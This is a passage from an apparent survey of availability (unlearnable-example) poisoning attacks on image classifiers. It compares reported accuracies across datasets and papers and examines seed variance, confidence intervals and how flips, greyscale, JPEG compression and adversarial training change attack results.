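The raw drop for VGG-19 is less than half of that for DenseNet-121 because VGG-19 had a lower clean accuracy, as with NTGA and the fully connected network on CIFAR-10. After clean training, VGG-19 reached 90.61% on CIFAR-10 but only 36.04% here, probably because the training settings suited it badly on this dataset.

A missing clean accuracy is a bigger problem on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, where most modern networks score around 90% or more. With DUNE, for example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues got a test accuracy of 6.78% for a ResNet18 and 2.37% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The transformer's lower score could mean that DUNE is stronger against it, or that it would have done worse than the ResNet even on clean data, as transformers trained from random weights on small datasets often do. Without a clean accuracy for either network,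 there is no way to tell which.

### Whether rankings carry over

Three recent papers report results for several attacks on both CIFAR-10 and the first 100 classes of ImageNet (ImageNet-100), always with a ResNet18. Each cell in the table gives the test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, then on ImageNet-100. SEM is a variant of the error-minimising attack. MI-UE, developed by Zhu and colleagues, makes the network's internal features for all images of a class as similar as possible.

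| Attack | *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* | Zhu and colleagues | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 26.52, 1.20 | 24.17, 1.26 | 18.26, 2.80 |
| REM | 30.26, 4.90 | 22.94, 13.74 | 25.81, 20.93 |
| LSP | 10.23, 4.40 | – | 22.73, 19.39 |
| OPS | 11.98, 3.30 | – | – |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51, 5.00 | – | – |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 29.85, 1.20 | – | – |
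| NTGA | – | 23.11, 8.42 | – |
| SEM | – | 14.78, 4.10 | – |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | – | 11.25, 4.95 | – |
| MI-UE | – | 9.95, 1.03 | – |
| URP (random noise) | – | – | 17.89, 55.28 |
| DUNE | – | – | 13.26, 6.78 |

The ranking of attacks changes from one dataset to the next. Zhu and colleagues found that the error-minimising attack was the weakest of six on CIFAR-10 but the second strongest on ImageNet-100. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, LSP falls from first to fourth, while Targeted Adversarial Poisoning rises from fifth to a tie for first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that random noise and the error-minimising attack had nearly the same effect on CIFAR-10 but were 52 points apart on ImageNet-100.

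A rank correlation summarises such changes. It is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. Calculated from the table, it is about −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three papers. With only five or six attacks per paper, we can't rule out moderate agreement, but these values don't support choosing an attack for large photographs by its CIFAR-10 score.

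Some of the reordering on ImageNet-100 also has little practical meaning, because the attacks all left test accuracy near chance. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, all six attacks left it between 1.20% and 5.00%, so the best removed 100% of what the network would have learned and the worst removed 94%. On CIFAR-10, the range was from 100% to 76%.

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) compares its own attack with seven others at a budget of 4/255 and describes the trends on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-100 as similar to those on CIFAR-10. That could be true even if the attacks rank differently on each dataset, for example if the new attack does well on all three while the others change rank.

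Image size can't be the only cause of the changes. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and number of training images as CIFAR-10, but ten times as many classes. Zhu and colleagues found that the error-minimising attack was already among the strongest on CIFAR-100, lowering test accuracy to 2.09%. DeepConfuse worked well on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, but in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* it only lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from a clean 75.23% to 54.66%.

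The ranking of attacks changes between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Wang, Ni and colleagues compared eight attacks on victim models trained from random weights. NTGA left the lowest accuracy on both CIFAR-10 (11.83%) and Tiny-ImageNet (4.26%), but most of the other attacks changed rank, and the rank correlation between the two datasets is about 0.3. They write that their own attack, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, scales well with the complexity of the dataset, but it ranked third on CIFAR-10 (12.34%) and sixth on Tiny-ImageNet (9.92%). Their claim has better support when victim models start from pretrained weights. The comparison also doesn't include the accuracy of a model trained on clean Tiny-ImageNet data, so the drops on that dataset can't be calculated.

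Papers also report different results for the same attack. The test accuracy for REM on ImageNet-100 is 4.90%, 13.74% or 20.93% depending on the paper, although all three report using a ResNet18 and the first 100 classes. For Transferable Unlearnable Examples, Zhu and colleagues got 4.95%, whereas *SoK* reported 56.16% on ImageNet-100. Results for the error-minimising attack are more consistent across the three papers. Zhu and colleagues got 1.26% with a budget of 8/255, so an accuracy as low as the 2.80% from Wang, Zhang and colleagues doesn't require the 16/255 budget that the official code allows.

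Comparisons on large photographs also tend to include fewer attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared DUNE with twelve other attacks on CIFAR-10 but only four on ImageNet-100. One likely reason is limited software support. Of the nine attacks that the *APBench* code can generate for ordinary labelled training, only three work with ImageNet-100: the error-minimising attack, REM and LSP. Four others, including DeepConfuse and NTGA, work only with CIFAR-10. A new attack can therefore rank first on ImageNet-100 without being compared with older attacks that might have done better.

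## How much repeated runs differ

Accuracy also varies when only the random seed changes. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation was only 0.23 percentage points, but accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. According to Picard, computer vision researchers widely treat a gap that large as significant.

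### Small causes

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023, revised 2024) examined why repeated runs differ. It used separate seeds for the starting weights, the image order and the augmentation, so that one could vary while the other two stayed fixed. Fixing two of them made the results more alike in short training runs but made no clear difference in long ones. Over 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, changing only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all three varied.

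Slightly changing a single weight can make two training runs differ almost as much as using different seeds. Jordan trained pairs of networks with identical seeds, but multiplied one weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Every update starts from the weights the previous update produced, so a tiny early difference can keep growing.

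Giving the clean control and the victim model the same seed probably doesn't make their random variation cancel out in the subtraction. Perturbing the whole training set is a much larger disturbance than changing one weight by a tenth of a per cent, so after a long training the two networks should be about as unrelated as if their seeds had differed.

Two networks from repeated runs can disagree on many test images but have similar accuracy, because each gets some right that the other gets wrong. If they disagree on 5% of the CIFAR-10 test set, they classify about 500 images differently, but their numbers of correct answers typically differ by only about 20.

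### Luck with the test images

In the main experiment, Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for several different lengths of time, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 6.6 points.

A network with higher test accuracy might really be better, or it might just suit those particular test images. To find out, Jordan split the test set in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 epochs they barely did, and the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

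Whether a fully trained network classified one test image correctly was almost independent of whether it classified another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. If all the images were independent, each with its measured chance of being classified correctly, test accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The actual figure was 0.149. From the excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points after 64 epochs of training and 0.52 after 4. Nearly all the variation between fully trained networks was therefore noise from the finite test set, while the briefly trained networks did differ in quality.

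For a task with two classes, Jordan derived a formula that estimates this noise without any repeated runs. With n test images,

> variance of test accuracy between runs ≈ error rate / (2n)

The formula assumes that the networks are calibrated as a group. If 30% of independently trained networks label each picture in a set "jellyfish", then 30% of those pictures must really show jellyfish. With any share q instead of 30%, the average error rate on such pictures is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is q(1 − q), half the error rate, and averaging over n pictures divides the variance by n. The formula also leaves out real differences between the networks, so it works only if they are small.

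For two-class tasks, calibration implies that the variance in test accuracy between runs is the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 10%, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points for 10,000 test images and 2.2 points for 100. Jordan tested it on 511 two-class tasks, made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways, and it closely predicted the variation between runs (R² = 0.996). For k classes, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by nk.

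The spread between runs also depends on the training setup, so a standard deviation of 0.15 points doesn't apply to every setup, even on clean CIFAR-10. Removing data augmentation gave 3.5 times as much variance as removing 80% of the training images, although both changes lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%.

### Why victim models differ more

Real differences between networks grow when the test images are of a different kind from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation in accuracy on several test sets. It was 0.034 points for the usual validation images, 0.071 for ImageNet-V2, a newer collection meant to resemble them, and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Jordan had no explanation for these increases.

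An availability attack creates a similar mismatch, because the victim model trains on perturbed images and is then tested on clean ones. Victim models should therefore vary more than clean controls. Jordan didn't study perturbed training data, so this is an inference, but the early attack papers mostly agree with it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation rose from 0.17 points on clean CIFAR-10 to 2.80 on perturbed CIFAR-10, and from 2.32 to 11.19 on their two-class ImageNet subset. Yuan and Wu's results, each from five runs, show the same tendency. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent with their spreads.

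| Dataset and victim model | Clean set | Attack | Perturbed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 99.49 ± 0.02 | NTGA, t = 4096 | 28.09 ± 8.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 91.92 ± 0.39 | NTGA, t = 8 | 33.29 ± 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 92.71 ± 0.15 | DeepConfuse | 54.99 ± 7.33 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 49.57 ± 0.12 | NTGA, t = 1 | 36.05 ± 0.07 |
| Two-class ImageNet, small convolutional | 96.00 ± 0.63 | NTGA, t = 512 | 62.60 ± 9.99 |

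The largest of these spreads are too big to come from luck with individual test images, so some of the victim models must have been better than others on many images at once. If a network's errors on different images are independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy can be at most 5 points on 100 test images and 0.5 points on 10,000, which is the sampling error at 50% accuracy. The 11.19 and 9.99 on ImageNet are about twice the limit for 100 images, and the 2.80 on CIFAR-10 is more than five times the limit for 10,000.

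The clean ImageNet networks, by contrast, varied about as much as the two-class formula predicts. For an error rate of 11.5% on 100 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and Feng and colleagues measured 2.32. The formula shouldn't be used for victim models, because calibration can fail badly after an attack. For example, networks that misclassify almost every handwritten 3 may all give the same wrong answers.

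A mismatch between training and test images probably doesn't explain all of the variation. The spread for DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10 is about ten times what Jordan found for sketches, and not every attack increases the variation. The accuracy of the fully connected network in the table varied no more after NTGA than before it. After DeepConfuse reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0.25%, the standard deviation was only 0.04 points, because accuracies that close to zero have little room to vary. Large spreads mostly occur when an attack partly works, perhaps because chance then determines how much each network learns about the real objects.

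Newer attacks also vary between runs, as far as their papers allow an estimate. Liu and colleagues report single accuracies, but two of their tables cover the same six augmentation settings for PIL on CIFAR-10, apparently with the same recipe. For example, the two tables give 12.87% and 15.98% with the usual flips and crops, 14.70% and 17.08% without augmentation, and 11.05% and 14.51% with MixUp, which blends pairs of images. The six pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 1.7 points per run, though with so few pairs anything from 1.1 to 3.7 is plausible. Their networks trained on clean images vary less. Six networks, each trained on 45,000 unaltered images, scored between 90.83% and 91.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

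Variation of this size also explains some odd results in the same paper. For example, when Liu and colleagues raised the share of images altered by the REM attack from 60% to 70%, accuracy rose from 83.13% to 86.93%. An unlucky run at 60% is a simpler explanation than the network benefiting from more altered images, which is unlikely.

### An interval for the drop

With r runs on each training set, the standard error of the accuracy drop is

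> √(s₁²/r + s₂²/r)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs on the clean and the perturbed set. For DeepConfuse on the two-class ImageNet subset, with ten runs each, that is √(2.32²/10 + 11.19²/10), or 3.6 points. The measured drop is 88.5 − 54.2 = 34.3 points. Because the standard deviations come from only ten runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 2, which gives roughly 26 to 42 points.

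The victim models' average test accuracy of 54.2% has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval from about 46% to 62%. The interval includes the chance level of 50%, so these runs can't show whether the models did better than guessing.

The interval for the drop covers only the variation between runs. It leaves out the error from testing every run on the same 100 images, which only more test images can reduce.

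Most of the well-known drops on CIFAR-10 are measured more precisely. DeepConfuse's drop of 48.5 points has a 95% interval of about 46 to 51, and NTGA's headline drop of 58.6 points for ResNet18 has an interval of about 56 to 61. The NTGA result with a spread of 9.99 in the table above is much less certain, with a drop of 33.4 points and an interval of about 20 to 47.

### New trainings or new perturbations

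A repeated run can mean training a new victim model on the same perturbed set, or computing the perturbations again and training a victim model on the new set. Most attacks compute perturbations with some randomness, for example in the surrogate's starting weights, so a second attempt produces different perturbations that may work better or worse.

With m perturbed sets and r trainings on each,

> variance of the average = (variance between sets)/m + (variance between trainings)/(m × r)

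Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between perturbed sets and 2 points between trainings on the same set. The average of ten trainings on a single perturbed set has a standard error of 2.1 points, because averaging over those trainings doesn't reduce the variation between sets. Training once on each of ten sets takes the same number of trainings and gives a standard error of 0.9 points. Ten results from a single set would also give a misleading estimate of the standard error, only 0.6 points, because they don't include the variation between sets.

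The right design depends on the claim. An owner about to release one dataset only needs to retrain on that set to learn how well its perturbations work. A claim that a method lowers accuracy by 60 points is about perturbed sets in general, so testing it requires several of them.

Published descriptions rarely make clear whether repeated runs used new perturbations or only new victim models. For example, Feng and colleagues report repeating each experiment ten times, Yuan and Wu report five distinct runs, and Li and colleagues report five runs with different random seeds. For DeepConfuse, a fixed set of perturbations seems more likely, since Yuan and Wu estimated that perturbing CIFAR-10 once takes five to seven days. Liu and colleagues tested NTGA on perturbed images released by its developers, so their NTGA result depends on one fixed set. They ran the official code themselves for most of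 the other attacks.

With newer methods, computing time is a weaker excuse for reusing one set of perturbations. Liu and colleagues needed about 41 seconds to compute PIL's perturbations for CIFAR-10, so ten new sets would take about seven minutes. REM's took them about 15 hours, so ten sets would take more than six days.

Nobody appears to have measured how much perturbed sets from the same attack differ. The closest comparison comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training data from a finished network. It also has two stages that involve chance, training the network and then running the removal procedure. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) measured the variation from each stage for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and a version of that dataset with 20 broader classes. For most methods, the first stage caused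 more variation than the second, so repeating only the removal would make the results look too consistent. Retraining victim models on one perturbed set likewise repeats only the second stage. It is unknown whether the first stage matters as much for availability attacks.

### Reporting the lowest result

If an attacker tries several settings and reports the lowest accuracy, the result is partly luck. For DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10, single runs have a standard deviation of 2.80 points. If six settings worked equally well and varied this much, the lowest of six single runs, one per setting, would on average be 3.5 points below the true mean. If each result were an average of five runs, the lowest would still be about 1.6 points too low on average.

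Yuan and Wu tried twelve combinations of t and surrogate, and NTGA's headline result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is the lowest of the twelve test accuracies, reached at t = 8. With the same surrogate, accuracy at t = 1 was only about 1.5 points higher, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs at t = 8. The choice of t = 8 may therefore be partly luck, but choosing the lowest result can't have exaggerated the drop of nearly 59 points by much.

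Yuan and Wu also suggest a way to choose t without training any victim models. Their formula predicts how accuracy develops during training, so the attacker can choose the t that should do the most damage by the point where people usually stop. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the predicted stopping points matched the real ones well. But the best t differed between victim models, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture may still choose badly.

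A simple way to avoid being misled by lucky seeds is to choose the setting first, then rerun it with new seeds and report only the new results. The PIL results include something close to this. Liu and colleagues tested eleven values of a parameter that balances the attack's two goals and chose 0.9, where accuracy with flips and crops was 15.98%, compared with 27.16% at the neighbouring value of 0.8. Their other results at 0.9 were even lower, at 12.77% and 12.87%, so the low accuracy at 0.9 evidently wasn't due to one lucky run.

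Researchers can also select favourable results without intending to. Picard points out that they usually adjust a method many times during development, and each adjustment also draws a new random outcome, so even changes that make no real difference amount to a search for a lucky seed. Reviewers add to this by preferring papers with better numbers. Picard was writing about attempts to raise accuracy, but for availability attacks the same pressure would favour victim models that happen to do badly.

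### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference and how much single runs vary. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed on each of the two training sets for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero in at least four out of five such studies. Differences and standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Question | True difference | Standard deviations of single runs | Trainings per set |
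|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack lower accuracy? | 50 | 0.17 and 2.80 | 2 |
| Does the attack lower accuracy? | 50 | 2.32 and 11.19 | 3 |
| Does the attack lower accuracy? | 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Does the attack lower accuracy? | 3 | 0.17 and 2.80 | 9 |
| Which of two attacks is stronger? | 3 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 7 |
| Which of two attacks is stronger? | 3 | 2.80 and 2.80 | 15 |
| Which of two attacks is stronger? | 0.5 | 1.7 and 1.7 | about 180 |

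If the usual spread between runs is known from elsewhere, a 50-point drop is convincing after just one training run on clean data and one on poisoned data. The second and third runs are for measuring that spread. Whether a 3-point drop is convincing depends on whether the victim models vary like clean networks or like DeepConfuse's victims.

Ranking attacks takes the most repeated runs. PIL and DUNE, for example, are only about half a point apart on CIFAR-10. Even if that gap were real and both papers had used the same recipe, confirming it could take about 180 training runs for each attack. When attacks are that close, it makes more sense to call a tie and compare them on something else.

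The attack papers from 2026 use far fewer runs than that. Li and colleagues average five runs, as do Cai and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues report one accuracy per setting and no spread. Five runs are plenty to establish a large drop. To show that one attack is stronger than another, their five-run averages have to differ by about 2.5 points if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.7, and by about 4 points if it is 2.80.

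Li and colleagues give no spreads either, so a reader has to borrow one from another paper. The gap in their main result easily exceeds such a spread. On a pretrained ResNet18, BAIT left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 14.40%, and the next strongest attack, Game Unlearnable Example, left it at 23.17%. They also write that BAIT clearly outperforms the other attacks on networks pretrained on other small datasets, but some of those gaps are probably too small for five runs to separate the attacks. When a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 learned from perturbed CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was 22.89% with BAIT and 24.77% with REM. On perturbed SVHN images, it was 11.27% with BAIT and 12.80% with Transferable Unlearnable Examples.

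Other measurements can vary widely between runs even when accuracy does not. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on clean MNIST digits, changing only the seed. The networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4%. Le and Cao then ran a program on each network that tried to prove, for each of 100 test digits, that changing every pixel by up to 0.007 could not alter the network's answer. It succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

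Those networks hadn't been attacked, but the result is a reason to be cautious about single measurements of how fragile victim models are. Liu and colleagues measured the fragility of networks trained on partly perturbed sets, but they gave one accuracy for each combination of attack and share of images perturbed, so the size of the effect for any one attack is uncertain. Its direction is much more certain, because it was the same for all eight attacks when half the images were perturbed.

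## How image processing and training method change the result

DeepConfuse did much less damage when Yuan and Wu ran it in 2021 than Feng and colleagues had reported in 2019. Variation between random seeds is far too small to explain the difference, and the perturbation budgets were almost the same. The table gives the test accuracies from both studies, with corrected drops in brackets.

| Dataset | Feng and colleagues, clean to perturbed (%) | Yuan and Wu, clean to perturbed (%) |
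|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.32 to 0.25 (1.11) | 99.49 to 46.21 (0.60) |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.28 to 28.77 (0.72) | 78.12 to 44.84 (0.49) |
| Two-class ImageNet | 88.5 to 54.2 (0.89) | 96.00 to 93.00 (0.07) |

The two studies differed in their networks, training and perturbations. Feng and colleagues used a deeper convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than for MNIST, while Yuan and Wu used one design throughout, with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Feng and colleagues trained with cross-entropy loss, while Yuan and Wu used squared error for this network and stopped training early. Yuan and Wu also generated new perturbations, explaining in their supplement that they ran DeepConfuse's released code with a surrogate of their own design. It is unclear which optimiser they used for the convolutional network, because they name plain stochastic gradient descent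 (SGD) in the paper but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, in the supplement.

Other results in the same paper narrow the possibilities a little. On two-class ImageNet, the new DeepConfuse perturbations lowered the test accuracy of five victim models by between 0.8 and 7.0 points. Three of the five trained with cross-entropy, so the squared-error loss can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues had found that their perturbations worked well against several standard architectures, which makes weaker perturbations a likely cause on ImageNet. On MNIST, the victim's architecture clearly mattered, since the same new perturbations left two fully connected networks with test accuracies of 15.48% and 17.50%.

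A third measurement also suggests that the perturbations contribute to the gap. *APBench* reports 15.19% for DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, where Yuan and Wu got 41.10%. Both trained the victim in very similar ways, with 200 epochs of SGD, the same initial learning rate, and random flips and crops. But *APBench* also used a ResNet18 as the surrogate. None of these studies varied the differences one at a time, so we can't attribute the gap to a single cause from the published data.

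### Flips, crops and colour

Liu and colleagues varied the image processing and trained a new clean control for each setting, which makes the effect of the processing easier to study. The table gives some of their test accuracies in per cent for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Every column after the first includes random flips and crops. Channel shuffling puts the red, green and blue values in a random order, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels.

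| Training data | No augmentation | Flips and crops | Greyscale | Channel shuffling | CutMix | MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 83.93 | 91.45 | 88.84 | 91.99 | 93.49 | 93.87 |
| Error-minimising | 21.43 | 24.82 | 89.15 | 57.64 | 29.39 | 48.26 |
| REM | 21.36 | 23.24 | 69.35 | 64.37 | 24.46 | 24.91 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 35.90 | 19.11 | 19.38 | 13.56 | 11.64 | 20.30 |
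| LSP | 16.06 | 23.92 | 82.79 | 73.04 | 21.11 | 26.41 |
| NTGA | 27.60 | 30.22 | 70.55 | 56.21 | 15.80 | 17.34 |
| SEP | 28.43 | 8.94 | 9.61 | 9.80 | 12.02 | 10.48 |
| AR | 16.89 | 17.57 | 38.38 | 14.25 | 14.05 | 15.87 |
| PIL | 14.70 | 12.87 | 17.01 | 10.88 | 10.79 | 11.05 |

Flips and crops greatly change the ranking of the attacks, though they are so routine that many papers barely mention them. SEP is the second weakest of the eight attacks without them and the strongest with them. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.07. Flips and crops also raised clean accuracy by 7.5 points while lowering accuracy under SEP by 19.5, so an augmentation that helps ordinary training can make an attack stronger.

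Greyscale has a much larger effect on some attacks. Under the error-minimising attack, accuracy is 24.82% with ordinary augmentation and 89.15% in greyscale, slightly above the clean control, so the corrected drop falls from 0.82 to zero. LSP's corrected drop falls from 0.83 to 0.08. SEP, PIL and Targeted Adversarial Poisoning still work well in greyscale.

This is probably because some perturbations depend on colour. Converting an image to greyscale usually replaces each pixel's three colour values with a weighted sum, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If an attacker raises a pixel's red value by 8 and lowers its green value by 4, the grey value changes by 0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4, or about 0.04, which is lost in rounding to a whole number. If the attacker raises all three values by 8, the grey value also rises by 8 and the perturbation remains.

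Processing can also make a shortcut unreliable without erasing it. Channel shuffling may leave a red pattern red or turn it green or blue each time the image is used in training, so a network that relies on the red version will often fail to detect the pattern. The object's shape stays the same and becomes relatively more useful for predicting the label. This may be why channel shuffling raised accuracy under LSP to 73.04%, although it did not weaken SEP or PIL.

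### JPEG compression

JPEG shrinks image files by discarding detail that people barely notice. It separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at lower resolution, and cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform shade to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The steps are larger for finer patterns and at lower quality settings.

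This rounding can delete a perturbation. If an attacker randomly moves every brightness value in a block up or down by 8, the typical strength of each wave pattern in the perturbation is also 8. At quality 50, the usual JPEG settings use a step of 99 for the finest pattern, so any strength below about 50 becomes zero and that part of the perturbation is lost, unless the photograph itself has a lot of fine detail there. The step for the block's average brightness is only 16, so broad patches of light and dark survive much better.

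Liu and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 training images at nine quality settings. The table gives the test accuracies for five of them.

| Training data | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 90.99 | 89.74 | 87.87 | 87.67 | 83.90 |
| Error-minimising | 25.75 | 44.15 | 55.12 | 70.94 | 80.94 |
| REM | 67.21 | 81.64 | 82.85 | 83.56 | 82.79 |
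| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 20.10 | 64.80 | 78.69 | 84.01 | 83.14 |
| LSP | 26.17 | 29.94 | 34.72 | 40.20 | 79.34 |
| NTGA | 41.57 | 53.70 | 63.48 | 67.31 | 74.64 |
| SEP | 12.18 | 64.09 | 83.08 | 87.08 | 82.43 |
| AR | 53.53 | 79.61 | 86.53 | 87.64 | 83.35 |
| PIL | 35.26 | 41.55 | 50.87 | 58.37 | 76.71 |

Even the mildest JPEG compression undoes much of the effect of REM and AR. SEP is the strongest attack at quality 90 but does almost nothing at quality 30, where accuracy is within 0.6 points of the clean control. LSP, which barely worked in greyscale, is the strongest attack at quality 30. Its patterns are blocks of colour, so they contain a lot of the broad variation that JPEG keeps.

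The compression quality that gives the highest test accuracy depends on the attack. Under AR, accuracy peaks near quality 30, and stronger compression lowers both it and the accuracy of the clean control. Under LSP, accuracy stays low until quality drops to 10. A paper that tests only one quality setting can therefore make an attack look either robust or useless.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was designed to protect networks from small changes to their inputs after training. It also works against many availability attacks. For each batch of training images, the version Liu and colleagues used goes through these steps:

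1. Calculate, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss.
2. Move every value in that direction by a quarter of the training radius ρ, the largest change the trainer allows.
3. Clip any value that is now more than ρ away from the value in the training image.
4. Repeat these three steps until there have been seven moves.
5. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

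The network therefore learns from versions of the images that are especially hard for it. In the notation used earlier, with rᵢ for the trainer's own change to image i, training looks for the weights w that minimise the average of

> max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ + rᵢ; w), yᵢ), over all rᵢ with ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ρ

Tao and colleagues showed in 2021 why this helps. If the attacker's changes δᵢ are no larger than ρ, the trainer can choose rᵢ = −δᵢ, which restores the clean image. The maximum loss is therefore at least as large as the loss on the clean image, so lowering the maximum lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. This doesn't guarantee full recovery, because the bound can be well above the clean loss, and seven steps may not find the true maximum. The argument also doesn't apply when ρ is smaller than the attacker's changes.

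Liu and colleagues tried four radii on CIFAR-10. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with the attacks ordered from strongest to weakest at a radius of 4/255.

| Training data | ρ = 2/255 | ρ = 4/255 | ρ = 8/255 | ρ = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 88.31 | 86.41 | 80.59 | 60.15 |
| REM | 29.01 | 42.84 | 82.67 | 62.88 |
| AR | 71.07 | 73.11 | 71.72 | 64.29 |
| SEP | 80.63 | 74.34 | 72.17 | 63.22 |
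| NTGA | 79.46 | 82.52 | 77.53 | 57.68 |
| PIL | 78.15 | 83.36 | 79.25 | 58.23 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 80.56 | 83.93 | 77.77 | 60.01 |
| LSP | 69.65 | 84.70 | 79.79 | 59.65 |
| Error-minimising | 87.04 | 85.91 | 80.21 | 62.53 |

REM uses an adversarially trained surrogate so that its perturbations will remain effective under adversarial training. It is by far the strongest attack when the adversarial training budget is 4/255. When that budget is 8/255, the same as REM's own, test accuracy rises to 82.67% and REM becomes the weakest of the eight attacks.

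Adversarial training also lowers the clean control's accuracy, to 60.15% at a radius of 16/255. The network trained on error-minimising images gets 62.53%, so the accuracy drop is −2.38 points. The drops for REM, SEP and AR are also negative. Liu and colleagues report only one accuracy for each network, so these small gains may be due to chance, but there is no sign that any of the four attacks reduces accuracy at this radius.

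They also write that PIL reduces accuracy at all four radii. The drops are 10.16, 3.05, 1.34 and 1.92 points. The last two are too small to establish from single runs.

### Subtracting from the wrong control

The 62.53% for the error-minimising attack is no lower than the accuracy of its matched control. A reader without that control might compare it with the 91.45% clean accuracy from ordinary CIFAR-10 training and infer a drop of 29 points. The table repeats the calculation for other recipes from Liu and colleagues.

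| Recipe | Attack | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Drop from matched control (points) | Drop from 91.45% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | PIL | 14.70 | 69.23 | 76.75 |
| Greyscale | Error-minimising | 89.15 | −0.31 | 2.30 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | AR | 83.35 | 0.55 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | PIL | 79.25 | 1.34 | 12.20 |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | Error-minimising | 62.53 | −2.38 | 28.92 |

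The error is the difference between the two clean accuracies, so it is the same for every attack under one recipe and doesn't change their order. It does distort comparisons between recipes. If 91.45% were the control throughout, adversarial training at 16/255 would seem to be a poor remedy for the error-minimising attack, when it actually removes the attack's effect but itself lowers the network's accuracy.

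The 29-point figure measures how much accuracy the trainer loses compared with ordinary training on clean images. An owner who wants to spoil the data for a scraper may care about this total loss. But the countermeasure can cause most of it, and in this case causes all of it.

### Different networks

The choice of victim model changes the result even when the rest of the recipe stays the same. Liu and colleagues trained five architectures on PIL images:

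| Network | CIFAR-10, clean to perturbed (%) | Corrected drop | SVHN, clean to perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92.11 to 12.77 | 0.97 | 95.64 to 15.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.54 to 20.32 | 0.87 | 95.30 to 18.19 |
| VGG-19 | 90.61 to 15.22 | 0.94 | 95.22 to 9.12 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.51 to 17.70 | 0.91 | 95.88 to 11.57 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 91.94 to 14.05 | 0.95 | 95.95 to 28.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the perturbed accuracies span 7.6 points. Some of that is chance. If the architectures made no difference and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, five runs would typically span about 4 points. On SVHN, the perturbed accuracies span 19 points, although the clean accuracies are within a point of each other. MobileNet-V2 is the least affected network on SVHN but among the most affected on CIFAR-10, so which networks are more vulnerable depends on the dataset, even for the same attack.

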